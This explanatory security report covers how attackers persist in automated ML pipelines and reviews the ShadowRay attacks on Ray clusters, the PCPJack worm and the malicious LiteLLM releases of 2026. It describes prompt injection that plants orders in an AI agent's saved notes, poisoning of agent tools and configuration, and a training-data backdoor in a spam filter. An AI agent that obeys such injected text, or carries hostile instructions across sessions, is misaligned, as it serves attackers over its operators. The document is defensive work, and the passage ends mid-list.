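# Hijacking of automated machine-learning pipelines and scheduled AI jobs: how attackers stay in, and which controls remove them

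## How automated machine-learning pipelines work and where an attacker can persist

A machine-learning pipeline is a series of automated steps that turns data and code into a trained model and puts the model into use. Companies automate these steps because models become less accurate as conditions change. A spam filter, for example, misses more spam as spammers change their wording, so companies have to retrain, test and release it again. Engineers call this automation MLOps, short for machine learning operations. MLOps borrows the practice of automatically building, testing and releasing each change from ordinary software development and, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *SecMLOps*, adds continuous training.

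Most of the steps start on a timer or in response to an event, often at night. Each one needs some kind of key or password to reach data, models or other machines. An attacker who controls a single step can make the company's machines repeat a malicious task every night without breaking in again.

### A spam filter's day

The email provider in this example is invented, but the parts of its pipeline are standard. The provider retrains its spam filter each night and scores new messages each hour.

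Customers press a button to report a message as spam, or to mark one in the spam folder as genuine. At five past every hour, a collector program copies these reports into the training data. It runs on an ordinary Linux server and holds a storage key that lets it write to that data. The program is started by cron, which MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) defines as a time-based job scheduler for Unix-like operating systems. (MITRE is an American non-profit that keeps two public catalogues of attack techniques, ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI systems.) An engineer once added a line to a file called the crontab, giving a time and a program, and cron has run the program on that schedule ever since.

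The retraining job starts at one in the morning. It needs a graphics processor, and the provider owns twenty machines that have one. An orchestrator, the software that decides which job runs on which machine and when, picks a free one. The provider uses Kubernetes as its orchestrator. Attackers have taken over clusters of Ray, another orchestrator, through the interface that accepts jobs. Kubernetes stores the nightly schedule in a record called a CronJob. At the scheduled time, it starts a container on the chosen machine. A container is a packaged copy of a program with the software it depends on, in this case the training program. This container also installs a few open-source packages every night. It holds a token, a secret string that lets a program act with a person's or a service's permissions. This token lets it read the training data and save a model file.

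Training ends at about three. The training program then notifies the service that hosts the company's code. This notice starts a workflow, a file in the code repository that lists automated steps and the event that triggers them. A machine called the runner carries out the steps. Here the hosting service supplies a new runner for each run and discards it afterwards. The runner loads the new model and tests it on 20,000 old messages whose correct labels the engineers know. The model passes if it catches at least 98 per cent of the spam and marks no more than one genuine message in a thousand as spam. For this step the runner has a short-lived token that lets it read the model file and the repository.

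If the model passes, the workflow's next step starts immediately on the same runner and uploads the file to a registry, where other machines fetch models, packages or container images by name and version. The upload uses a different token, which has permission to publish new versions. An engineer created this token two years ago and saved it in the hosting service's settings, where every run of the workflow can use it.

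Deployment starts when a new version arrives in the registry. A small program on the cluster fetches the file and copies it to the mail servers, replacing yesterday's version. The program's credential is the most powerful one used in the nightly run, since it can change what runs on the machines that serve customers.

From then on, a timer on each mail server starts the scoring program every hour, on the hour. The program loads the model, scores every message received since the last run and moves likely spam out of the inbox, using a credential that gives access to customers' mailboxes. The timer is part of systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux machines. According to MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2020), a systemd timer consists of two files with the same name, a timer file that sets the schedule and a service file that specifies the program to start.

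At seven, another timer starts an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) on an office server. The agent reads the night's logs, writes a summary for the engineers and proposes fixes to the pipeline's code. It works from an instruction file and notes it saved on earlier mornings, and its token lets it read logs and propose changes in the repository. Meanwhile, customers are correcting the filter's mistakes, and the collector picks up their corrections at five past the hour.

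No engineer intervened during those 24 hours. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) describes a release step that combines automated evaluation with manual review. The hypothetical provider has dropped the manual review because someone would have to get up at 3 a.m. to do it.

### Why changing the instructions is enough

An attacker usually doesn't need to break into a runner, which is hard. *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* (Gazzillo, 2026) distinguishes program code, which ends up in the product, from pipeline code, which automates making the product. In the spam filter, the scoring program is program code; the training script, the workflow file and the CronJob are pipeline code. Companies that rent out runners protect them with virtual machines and network controls, but pipeline code running inside those protections can use whatever the developers have given it,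 including source code, artifacts (the finished packages, images and model files) and credentials. Anyone who can alter the workflow file can therefore get the publishing token without attacking the runner. The hosting service starts the machine, supplies the token and runs the attacker's steps along with the legitimate ones.

Attackers can sometimes compromise a pipeline without changing the victim's own files. Many developers had set up their pipelines to download and run a script from Codecov, a tool that measures how much of a program its tests exercise. Attackers altered the script at its source so that it sent each pipeline's credentials to a server they controlled. According to Gazzillo, the attack led to thousands of stolen credentials and hundreds of breached customer sites. Attackers compromised XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux, without involving a hosting service. They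 hid a backdoor in files that looked like compression tests, then changed the build scripts so that anyone who compiled the library linked the backdoor into it.

Gazzillo argues that these attacks all send information where it should not go, such as credentials to an outside server or test files into a compiled library. A defender could therefore block such flows however the attacker reached the pipeline code. The argument is persuasive for software, but it does not cover training data, which is neither pipeline code nor program code but still determines what the finished model does. A rule about permitted flows would allow a false spam report, for example, because the report travels from the customer's button to the training job by the route that the engineers built for it.

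Surveys of machine-learning security cover the data because they go through the pipeline part by part. *Towards Secure MLOps* maps the techniques in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue onto the stages of the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues place data poisoning in the training phase and adversarial examples in the phase where the model is in use. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a finished model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide the attack surface into learned models, data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. They also say that, for someone who already has access to the systems, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI component is often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature.

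In one of their cases, from late 2022, somebody uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public registry for Python. The nightly builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, depended on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own registry, and under a common setting the installer preferred the public copy. The fake package collected user names, environment variables (where pipelines often keep their tokens) and files from home directories. If the spam filter's training job had depended on those builds, it could have installed the fake package during its unattended run at one in the morning.

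These surveys are all organised by where an attack gets in, but an engineer cleaning up afterwards also needs to know which parts of the pipeline it can persist in.

### Five places where an attack can stay

Persistence is any means by which an attacker's access or malicious task survives restarts, updates, new sessions or clean-up. MITRE's *Persistence* focuses on access, describing techniques that attackers use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". In a pipeline, the malicious task matters as much as access. For example, a spam filter that lets one sender's messages through every hour still benefits the attacker, even if the attacker lost the last login months ago.

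The simplest place for an attacker to persist is a timer or job definition. Suppose an attacker spends ten minutes on a mail server and adds a second systemd timer beside the legitimate one. Restarting the server doesn't remove the timer, because its files are on disk, and MITRE notes that attackers set such timers to run at startup as well as on a schedule. Reinstalling the scoring program also leaves the files in place, and changing passwords doesn't help because the timer runs without a login. Wiping the whole server removes the timer, but systemd also accepts timers from a user's own directory, so an engineer who restores that directory from a backup also restores any timer saved there.

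Wiping a machine does not remove the CronJob, because the record belongs to the whole cluster and Kubernetes will run the job on another machine. Orchestrators can also keep a set number of containers running, which, as MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2021) points out, automates persistence for the attacker, because the orchestrator replaces a malicious container when someone deletes it. A scheduled workflow file is even more durable in one respect, because it is stored in the repository and outlasts every runner that executes it.

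An attacker can also persist in the model artifact. Holding the publishing token for a minute is enough to upload a doctored model as the newest version. Model files can contain program code as well as numbers. In the ATLAS catalogue, MITRE (2020) warns that some formats, including Python's pickle, can execute code when a program loads them, and that a model containing malware may otherwise work as expected. Restarting the mail server loads the same file again, and reinstalling downloads the bad version from the registry again. Changing passwords does not remove the file.

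Nightly retraining replaces a doctored model with a new one. But if the attacker tampered with something the training job depends on, such as its container image or one of its packages, every retraining runs the malicious code again. Packages are a realistic route. In 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models.

A stored credential is unusual because the attacker's copy may not be on the company's machines. If the attacker copies the two-year-old publishing token to a computer elsewhere, no scan of the provider's servers will find that copy, and restarting, reinstalling or retraining won't disable it. People often try changing the password of the person who created the token, but this often fails because many services treat the two separately. The token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it. Agents make such tokens easier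 to find. MITRE observes that agents need credentials for the tools and services they call, and that people often leave these in configuration files for convenience.

An attacker can also persist in the morning agent's saved instructions. The logs it reads contain text from outsiders, such as the subject lines of messages that made the scoring program fail. If one of those lines reads like an order, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. If the model also writes the order into its notes, the attack no longer depends on the log, because each new session opens the same notes. Restarting the agent therefore doesn't remove the order, and reinstalling it usually doesn't either, because the agent's settings and notes are usually kept as the user's own files. Retraining or replacing the language model also leaves the order in place, since it is stored outside the weights, the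 numbers that a model learns in training.

An attacker with access to the agent's machine can edit the configuration directly, without injection. MITRE notes that such a change persists beyond any single agent and affects every agent that shares the file. An attacker may also persist through a tool the agent uses, even when the agent's own files are clean. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes attackers who alter a tool's description or hidden logic, which gives them long-term influence over what the agent does.

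Finally, an attacker can persist in the training data and the weights, which need separate attention because either can stay compromised after the other is repaired. Suppose the attacker opens three hundred ordinary mail accounts and uses them to repeatedly rescue messages containing one odd phrase from the spam folder. The model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of genuine mail. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram illustrate backdoors with a well-known experiment in which a model recognised stop signs correctly until someone added a yellow square, and then classified them as speed-limit signs. The nightly test would not catch the spam filter's backdoor, because none of the 20,000 old messages contains the phrase.

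Restarting machines, reinstalling software and changing passwords don't remove any of this. Retraining on the same reports teaches the model the same behaviour again. Even if engineers find and delete the false reports, MITRE cautions that the trained model can keep the behaviour. A provider that saves money by starting each night's training from the previous night's weights could carry the behaviour into each new model.

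An attacker who still has access to one of the five places can also use it to get back into another. For example, an unrevoked token lets the attacker publish a doctored artifact again, and an overlooked timer can copy the new token an hour after the engineers issue it.

### How MITRE's catalogues classify them

ATT&CK and ATLAS both use tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as persistence, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. The current version of ATT&CK, version 20, took effect on 13 October 2026. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its Enterprise part, which covers company networks, now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and some of the new ones concern AI. ATLAS is at release 2026.07 and has 16 tactics.

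ATT&CK's Scheduled Task/Job technique has sub-techniques for cron, systemd timers and container orchestration jobs, so it covers the spam filter's collector, hourly scoring and nightly retraining. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* (2025) describes how attackers get malicious code into a build pipeline, and how a runner on a company's own hardware can give them a foothold inside the network. MITRE lists this technique only under Execution. That fits a single malicious run, but a planted workflow that runs every night is also persistence, and a defender who searches ATT&CK by tactic will not find it under Persistence.

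MITRE's ATLAS defines persistence in almost the same words as ATT&CK, but its examples are poisoned training data and manipulated models instead of hijacked code and startup code. It lists nine techniques under the tactic, not counting sub-techniques. Manipulate AI Model covers doctored model files and weights, and Training Data Poisoning covers the false spam reports. Two others apply to the morning agent. They are AI Agent Context Poisoning, which includes its saved notes, and Modify AI Agent Configuration. None of the nine covers the use of a timer to persist. The closest ATLAS entry covers the triggers that activate an agent, such as an incoming email, but MITRE lists it under Discovery, as something an attacker might want to find out. Credentials in an agent's configuration appear under Credential Access, which describes the theft but not the months of access that may follow.

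MITRE also grades each ATLAS technique by how far it has progressed in practice. It grades Training Data Poisoning and hiding malware in a model file as "realized", meaning that real attackers have used them. Tampering with a model's weights and both of the agent techniques have a lower grade, "demonstrated".

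## Ray clusters taken over through their job interface

Ray is open-source software that splits a Python program, such as a training script, into tasks and sends each one to a machine with a free processor. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the firms that use it in production. Ray accepts jobs through a network interface, and for most of its history it did not check who sent them. Since at least September 2023, attackers have been taking over Ray clusters whose owners left that interface open to the internet.

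### Why a job gives control of a cluster

In a Ray cluster, one machine, the head node, coordinates the others. It also serves a web dashboard, on network port 8265 by default, where engineers can see the machines, running tasks and logs. The same service accepts jobs through an interface called the Jobs API. A job is a command and any files it needs. If the email provider in the spam-filter example used Ray for its nightly retraining, a timer would send a request to this interface at 1 a.m., and Ray would start the training program.

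An attacker who can reach port 8265 can send the same kind of request with a different command. Ray's official documentation page *Security* states that Ray runs whatever code it receives, whether a tuning experiment or a rootkit (a program that hides an intruder's presence). It adds that Ray does not isolate the jobs on a cluster from one another or restrict what each developer can do there. A malicious job can therefore usually read the files and environment variables of legitimate jobs on the same cluster, including their tokens.

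The attacker uses Ray's job interface just as the cluster's own engineers do, so a tool that scans code for errors finds nothing. Most vulnerabilities are programming mistakes that an update corrects, but for two years no update closed this interface.

### The first campaign

In late 2023 Bishop Fox, Protect AI and Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray to Anyscale. Anyscale fixed four of them in version 2.8.1 but disputed the fifth, the missing check on the Jobs API (CVE-2023-48022).

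In March 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells tools for detecting attacks on running software, reported that attackers were already using the disputed flaw. It named the campaign ShadowRay and called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through weaknesses in AI infrastructure. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, before researchers disclosed the flaw. It was a reverse shell, a connection that a compromised machine opens to the attacker, who then types commands through it.

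Most of the compromised clusters that Oligo Security identified held cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool. The credentials on the clusters were probably worth more than the mining. Oligo found production database passwords, private login keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. It also found tokens for Hugging Face, a site where companies publish models, which would have let an attacker overwrite a company's models for everyone who downloads them.

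The report also valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have compromised at almost a billion dollars. That figure is based on rental prices, so it is a poor measure of what the victims lost. The most expensive machines cost $858,480 each to rent on demand for a year, so a year's rental of fewer than 1,200 of them would come to a billion dollars.

### ShadowRay 2.0

Twenty months later, different attackers, who called themselves IronErn440, were using the same flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe the campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0*. They and their colleagues at Oligo noticed it in early November 2025, but it may have started in September 2024.

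The attackers began by sending a small job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job only made the machine contact an address they were watching, which showed them which clusters were vulnerable. They then sent larger jobs. When one failed, Ray wrote the error message to the job log, which the attackers could read before correcting their code and trying again. Much of that code had the explanatory comments and tidy error handling typical of a language model's output, and Lumelsky and Elbaz conclude that a model probably wrote it.

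The attackers then used Ray's own scheduler to spread through each cluster. Ray lets a program choose which machine a task runs on. The malicious job got a list of all the working machines from Ray and submitted a task to each one, without needing passwords or a second vulnerability. One of the clusters had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. Compromised clusters also searched the internet for other open dashboards, which made the malware a worm.

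The malware set up several ways to stay on the machines it reached. A cron job downloaded and ran a script from a GitLab project every 15 minutes. The malware also ran systemd services with names that suggested a DNS filter or a health monitor. The attackers added commands to a file that runs whenever a user opens a shell, and on at least one machine they added their own key to the list of keys that can log in as root. These methods work independently, so deleting the cron job leaves the services running, and changing the root password leaves the key valid.

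The mining software was meant to take about 60 per cent of a cluster's processors, which left enough for the owner's jobs to keep running, though Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw machines at 99 or 100 per cent. Graphics processors were harder to check. On one cluster, a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed no use. The scripts also killed rival miners, because several groups were competing for the same clusters.

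As in the first campaign, the attackers did more than mine cryptocurrency. They took credentials that gave full access to a production database. One server was connected to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as everything the company had done for years. The attackers also used clusters to flood other websites with traffic.

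GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had a new repository on GitHub. GitHub blocked their account on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz take the speed as a sign that the recovery was automated. In this second phase, the attackers' mining account rose to first place among the more than one hundred accounts in its pool.

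The takedowns had some effect. After 5 November, a timer that pointed to the deleted GitLab project would have had nothing to download, although miners already running could continue. The researchers later found new cron entries that pointed to GitHub. They do not explain how the attackers moved older victims to the new address, but the attackers had login keys and reverse shells on some machines, and they could still use the job interface on any cluster whose owner had not closed it.

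### Removing the miner but not the timer

A miner is easy to notice because it slows the machine down, and an engineer will naturally stop it and delete its file. Suppose this malware had infected the email provider's twenty graphics machines. An engineer starts removing the miner at 9:05 and spends three minutes on each machine. The first is clean at 9:08, but at 9:15 its timer downloads the script again and the miner returns. When the engineer finishes the last machine at 10:05, eighteen of the twenty are mining again because their timers ran at 10:00. The other two start again at 10:15.

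Killing all twenty miners at once with a script doesn't solve the problem. Cron runs by the clock, so it reinfects all the machines together, on average seven and a half minutes later and never more than fifteen. An engineer who checks for five minutes after the clean-up has a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The check has to last longer than the full fifteen minutes, and even then it could miss another timer, such as one that runs once a day. One forgotten cron entry runs 252 times between six on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning.

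The timer fetches whatever script the attackers published most recently, so the miner that returns may not be the one the engineer deleted. Between 2 and 4 November, the attackers changed the pattern their scripts used to identify their own miner and leave it running. A defender who blocks the old miner by its name or hash (a fingerprint computed from a file's contents) may not catch the new one. Lumelsky and Elbaz estimate that such changes reached the whole botnet within hours. The timer runs every 15 minutes, so any machine that was online should have received them within that time.

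Blocking the download address would also stop the timer from fetching code, but only until the attackers move the code to another address. If the address belongs to GitHub, the company's own pipelines may need it too. Replacing the machines with new ones built from a clean image is more thorough, because it removes the timer, the disguised services and the login key together. But if port 8265 is still open, the worm can find the new machines the same way it found the old ones, which is one reason the order of clean-up matters.

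### How many clusters are exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz give two counts of Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, "over 200,000" in one place and "more than 230,000" in another. They credit Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for the charts showing growth in the number of exposed servers. They say that attackers had compromised some of the servers and that others were honeypots, decoys that researchers put online to record attacks, but they don't say how many were in either group.

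The growth is also uncertain. The text compares the new count with "a few thousand" servers at the time of the first campaign, while a chart caption gives a tenfold increase. An increase from 5,000 to 200,000 would be fortyfold. The counts are also easy to misread as numbers of victims. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, a news report from August 2026, says that more than 230,000 exposed servers "were scanned" in the campaign, which is more than Oligo claimed. However, the counts can understate the number of machines involved, because the dashboard runs on the head node and one exposed server can represent a cluster of a thousand machines. The counts are good evidence that many people expose Ray to the internet, but they don't reliably indicate how many servers attackers have compromised.

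### The dispute over who should provide the protection

The official entry for the flaw, as reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, includes Anyscale's objection that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". Ray's maintainers require users to enforce security and isolation outside the cluster, with firewalls, private networks or a proxy that checks logins. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale regarded the open interface as a feature essential to Ray's design. Anyscale accepted that a check on who may submit jobs was overdue, but postponed the work because it was complex and could break existing installations.

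Oligo replies that users don't provide this isolation, and that Ray did not make it easy to do so. The official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes set the dashboard to listen on every network interface. Industry experts whom the researchers consulted had not heard of the Jobs API. Many scanning tools also miss the flaw because they skip entries marked "disputed". In March 2024 Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities did not list it, although it had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The CVE programme takes no side when it marks an entry as disputed.

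Oligo has a commercial interest because its product detects such attacks, and Anyscale has an interest in not having its design called a vulnerability. They agree on most of the technical facts, including that anyone who reaches the port can run code, and both recommend firewalls. They disagree about whether a warning in the documentation is enough when the software is open by default. Anyscale is right that a login check would not make it safe to put Ray on the public internet. But Oligo has the stronger argument about defaults, because so many people exposed their clusters despite the warning.

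Some platforms offer part of the protection, but customers have to apply it themselves. Google Cloud advises customers who run Ray on its Kubernetes service to restrict access to the Ray interface with network rules, because Ray has no authentication for submitting jobs. It also suggests withholding the Kubernetes credential from Ray's containers, since Ray jobs should not normally need it. That advice addresses a real problem, because in the first campaign Oligo found the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes running with administrator permissions.

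### Version 2.52.0 and optional tokens

Anyscale's position shifted in November 2025, when Emre Saglam announced on the company's blog that Ray would have its own authentication. He conceded that Ray had until then had none between a user's browser and the dashboard. The cluster and all its users share one token, and Ray drops any request that arrives without it (Saglam 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*). The feature arrived in version 2.52.0, which piwheels' *ray* page lists as released on 21 November, three days after Oligo published its account of ShadowRay 2.0.

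The announcement described the feature as "an opt-out", but Ray 2.52.0 shipped with authentication off by default. Within a week, VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, which credits the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh, listed that default as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, with a severity of 9.3. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the US government's record of the entry, VulnCheck withdrew it at the request of MITRE, which has a senior role in the CVE programme. The reasons were that an open default is not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and that the entry conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

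The first reason lets a vendor dismiss the problem by declaring what its product is for. The second is more convincing, because both entries describe the same open interface. The disputed 2023 entry is therefore the only warning for a company running 2.52.0 with authentication off, and a scanner may ignore it.

### The browser flaw and the three-day deadline

Version 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a different flaw that affects Ray on a developer's own computer. When a developer tests Ray on a laptop, it normally accepts connections only from that laptop. However, scripts from websites open in the laptop's browser run on the same machine, so they can still send requests to Ray. Ray tried to reject these requests by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, but Firefox and Safari allow scripts to change it.

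Browsers also restrict how a script from one site can communicate with another. Saglam (2026) explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that researchers got round this with DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat the attacker's website and the local Ray service as the same site. An attacker could then run commands on the laptop of a developer who opened a malicious page or merely saw a malicious advertisement. The attack did not work in Chrome, which does not let scripts change the label. Ray 2.52.0 replaced the check with proper controls on which websites may connect.

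On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added this flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal civilian agencies until 20 August to fix it. The directive behind the catalogue allows such short deadlines for flaws CISA considers especially risky. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), attackers can also use the flaw against other Ray systems on a nearby network.

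Both ShadowRay campaigns relied on CVE-2023-48022, the open job interface, rather than the browser flaw. A company that updated to Ray 2.52.0 to meet CISA's deadline therefore fixed the browser flaw but left the job interface open to attack, unless it also turned on authentication or put the cluster behind a firewall.

CISA also has not said who was exploiting the browser flaw, but one group is known to have tried. Godinho, in *RondoDox Botnet*, tracked a network of compromised devices whose operators used 174 different exploits against honeypots between May 2025 and February 2026. They added this one on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE entry appeared but apparently three days after the fix. (Saglam dates version 2.52.0 to 26 November, the day of the security advisory, which would put the attempts before the fix.) Godinho explains that a demonstration of the attack was already public.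 But the operators built their version with the browser label that Ray rejects, so it would not have worked.

RondoDox was also contacting servers directly, not through a victim's browser. A scanner that can reach an open dashboard does not need the browser flaw, because the job interface will accept its commands anyway. These attempts are therefore poor evidence that anyone was attacking developers through their browsers. CISA may have seen something more specific, and Saglam calls the listing accurate.

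### A worm that doesn't mine

Relying on the network alone became even harder to justify in spring 2026. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm, found on 28 April, that steals credentials from cloud systems and removes the tools of a rival group, TeamPCP. The worm looks for port 8265 both on the internet and inside its victims' networks. When it finds a Ray cluster there, it submits a job that collects credentials and installs the worm. SentinelLABS does not link this to a CVE number, but the method matches the open job interface issue from 2023.

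PCPJack can submit jobs to a cluster that isn't exposed to the internet if it has infected any machine that can reach the cluster, such as an old web server on the same network. Those requests don't pass through the firewall at the edge of the network. Saglam similarly points out that a network boundary offers limited protection, because every machine inside it is in effect authorised to submit work.

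The worm also leaves fewer signs than ShadowRay 2.0 did. It has no miner, so processor use and electricity costs don't jump. If it has root access, it installs itself as a service that looks like system monitoring. Otherwise it uses cron to check every five minutes whether it is still running, and restarts itself if it isn't. This timer starts a copy already on the machine, while the ShadowRay 2.0 timer downloaded its script each time. Shutting down the attacker's storage would therefore not stop PCPJack from restarting.

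### Authentication by default

Ray is making token authentication the default in stages. Version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026, turned it on for local clusters, where a script starts Ray on the developer's own machine. Version 2.61 will extend it to every cluster, including the large remote ones that were the most valuable targets in both ShadowRay campaigns. That version was not out at the end of November, when the newest release on PyPI was 2.60.1. According to Ray's documentation for current releases, an engineer who starts a head node from the command line without a token gets an open cluster and a warning in the log. From 2.61, the same command will fail unless a token exists or the engineer has deliberately turned authentication off.

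Many users will take longer. While 2.59.0 was still the newest release, versions 2.53 to 2.58 made up just over half of the previous quarter's downloads on pepy.tech. Those versions fix the browser flaw but leave tokens off. The figures are only a rough guide to what people run, because they include automated downloads and 2.59.0 had little time to spread.

Tokens would have blocked the anonymous jobs that began both campaigns, but they are much less useful against an attacker who is already inside. According to Ray's documentation, every machine in the cluster has the same token, stored by default as plain text in a file in the user's home directory. A malicious job running under the same user account can read that file, and PCPJack already searches home directories for files containing secrets. The token doesn't expire, so an attacker who has copied it can submit jobs again after a clean-up,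 until somebody restarts the cluster with a new token.

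## LiteLLM's two malicious releases in 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library and server that lets programs call more than 100 language models using OpenAI's request format, as Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* explains. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026 on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. In March, they stole a publishing token and uploaded the packages directly. LiteLLM's maintainers then rebuilt the release pipeline, but in October an attacker got the rebuilt pipeline to build, sign and publish the malware.

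### Why attackers want a model gateway

Companies often run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server between their own programs and the AI providers. If the email provider in the spam-filter example had one, its morning agent would send each request to the gateway, which would add the right provider's key, forward the request and record the cost. The agent would not need any provider's key, because the gateway would store them all in one database. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), this is why the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems end up there. Thieves can use such keys immediately to run models on the victim's account and at the victim's expense.

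LiteLLM is also on many machines whose owners never chose it, because other packages depend on it. When FutureSearch published *LiteLLM Hack* in March, PyPI had 2,337 such packages. People and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign did not specifically target AI systems. It spread through developer tools, and LiteLLM was one of the projects it reached.

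### From a security scanner to a publishing token

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks containers and other software for security problems. On 19 March 2026, attackers gained control of the repository that many pipelines use to run Trivy and moved its version tags to a malicious release. Tags are labels that anyone who controls a repository can point at different code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group whose tools the PCPJack worm removes. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to JavaScript packages, then to a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM.

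The malicious Trivy collected whatever credentials it could find in each pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, attribute the exposure of the company's credentials to three weaknesses. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a service that runs build pipelines. That environment also held the credentials for publishing releases, which did not expire. Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token, although a scanner never needed to publish anything. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have prevented the March releases.

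The attackers used the token to bypass LiteLLM's pipeline and upload version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, followed by 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public repository. Dholakia and Jaff found no malicious code in the repository's main branch, so reviewing the public source code before installing would not have revealed the malicious code.

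Both versions searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway server's code, so it ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts. If the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it read the cluster's secrets and tried to start a privileged container on every machine. Each container then installed a backdoor on the machine itself.

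The malware encrypted what it stole with a public key, and Snyk reports that researchers at Wiz found the same key in the Trivy and Checkmarx attacks. Only someone with the matching private key could read the stolen data, so a copycat would have gained nothing by reusing the code with that key. The shared key is therefore good evidence that one group carried out all three attacks.

A bug in the malicious code exposed version 1.82.8. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a code editor plugin that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malicious start-up file launched a new Python process, which ran the file again and launched another, until McMahon's computer ran out of memory. He opened a public issue on GitHub at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded it with 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds, then closed it as "not planned" from a maintainer's account.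 They evidently controlled that GitHub account as well as the PyPI token.

### How long the March versions were available

Published estimates of how long people could install the malicious releases before PyPI quarantined them range from about 40 minutes to about three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives "about 40 minutes", and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25 UTC. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours, and Snyk gives about three, with the quarantine at roughly 13:38. PyPI's own figure is two hours and 32 minutes.

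PyPI's figure is the best one because PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it fits the other evidence. McMahon opened the issue 23 minutes after the supposed quarantine at 11:25. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes the transcript of McMahon's investigation, in which a fresh download from PyPI still contained the malicious file. PyPI received its first report an hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counted from the first upload, PyPI's figure puts the start of the quarantine at about 13:11.

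The difference matters to anyone checking old logs. If an hourly job installed the newest LiteLLM at noon UTC, it was safe by LiteLLM's 40-minute estimate but probably received malware by PyPI's figure. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate. It told everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check. PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by 16:00. A wide window is sensible because a company's own package cache can keep supplying a file after PyPI blocks it.

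The download counts differ for the same reason. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46 minutes, or about 1,000 a minute. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period, or about 780 a minute. PyPI estimates from this that 40 to 50 per cent of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Many had no version limit to prevent this. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent allowed the malicious versions.

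Neither count gives the number of victims. An automated build system can download the same package many times a day, and 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never loaded the gateway code. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported a larger estimate of the damage, more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines, in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. The exposure is stated as fact in the headline, but the wording in the summary is only that the releases "may have exposed" those credentials.

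### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM paused its releases, replaced its publishing keys and moved its maintainers to new accounts. It deleted about 6,000 old branches from its repository because an attacker could have used them to run workflows. It also brought in Veria Labs and Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, to check its code and earlier releases.

On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 through a new pipeline. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

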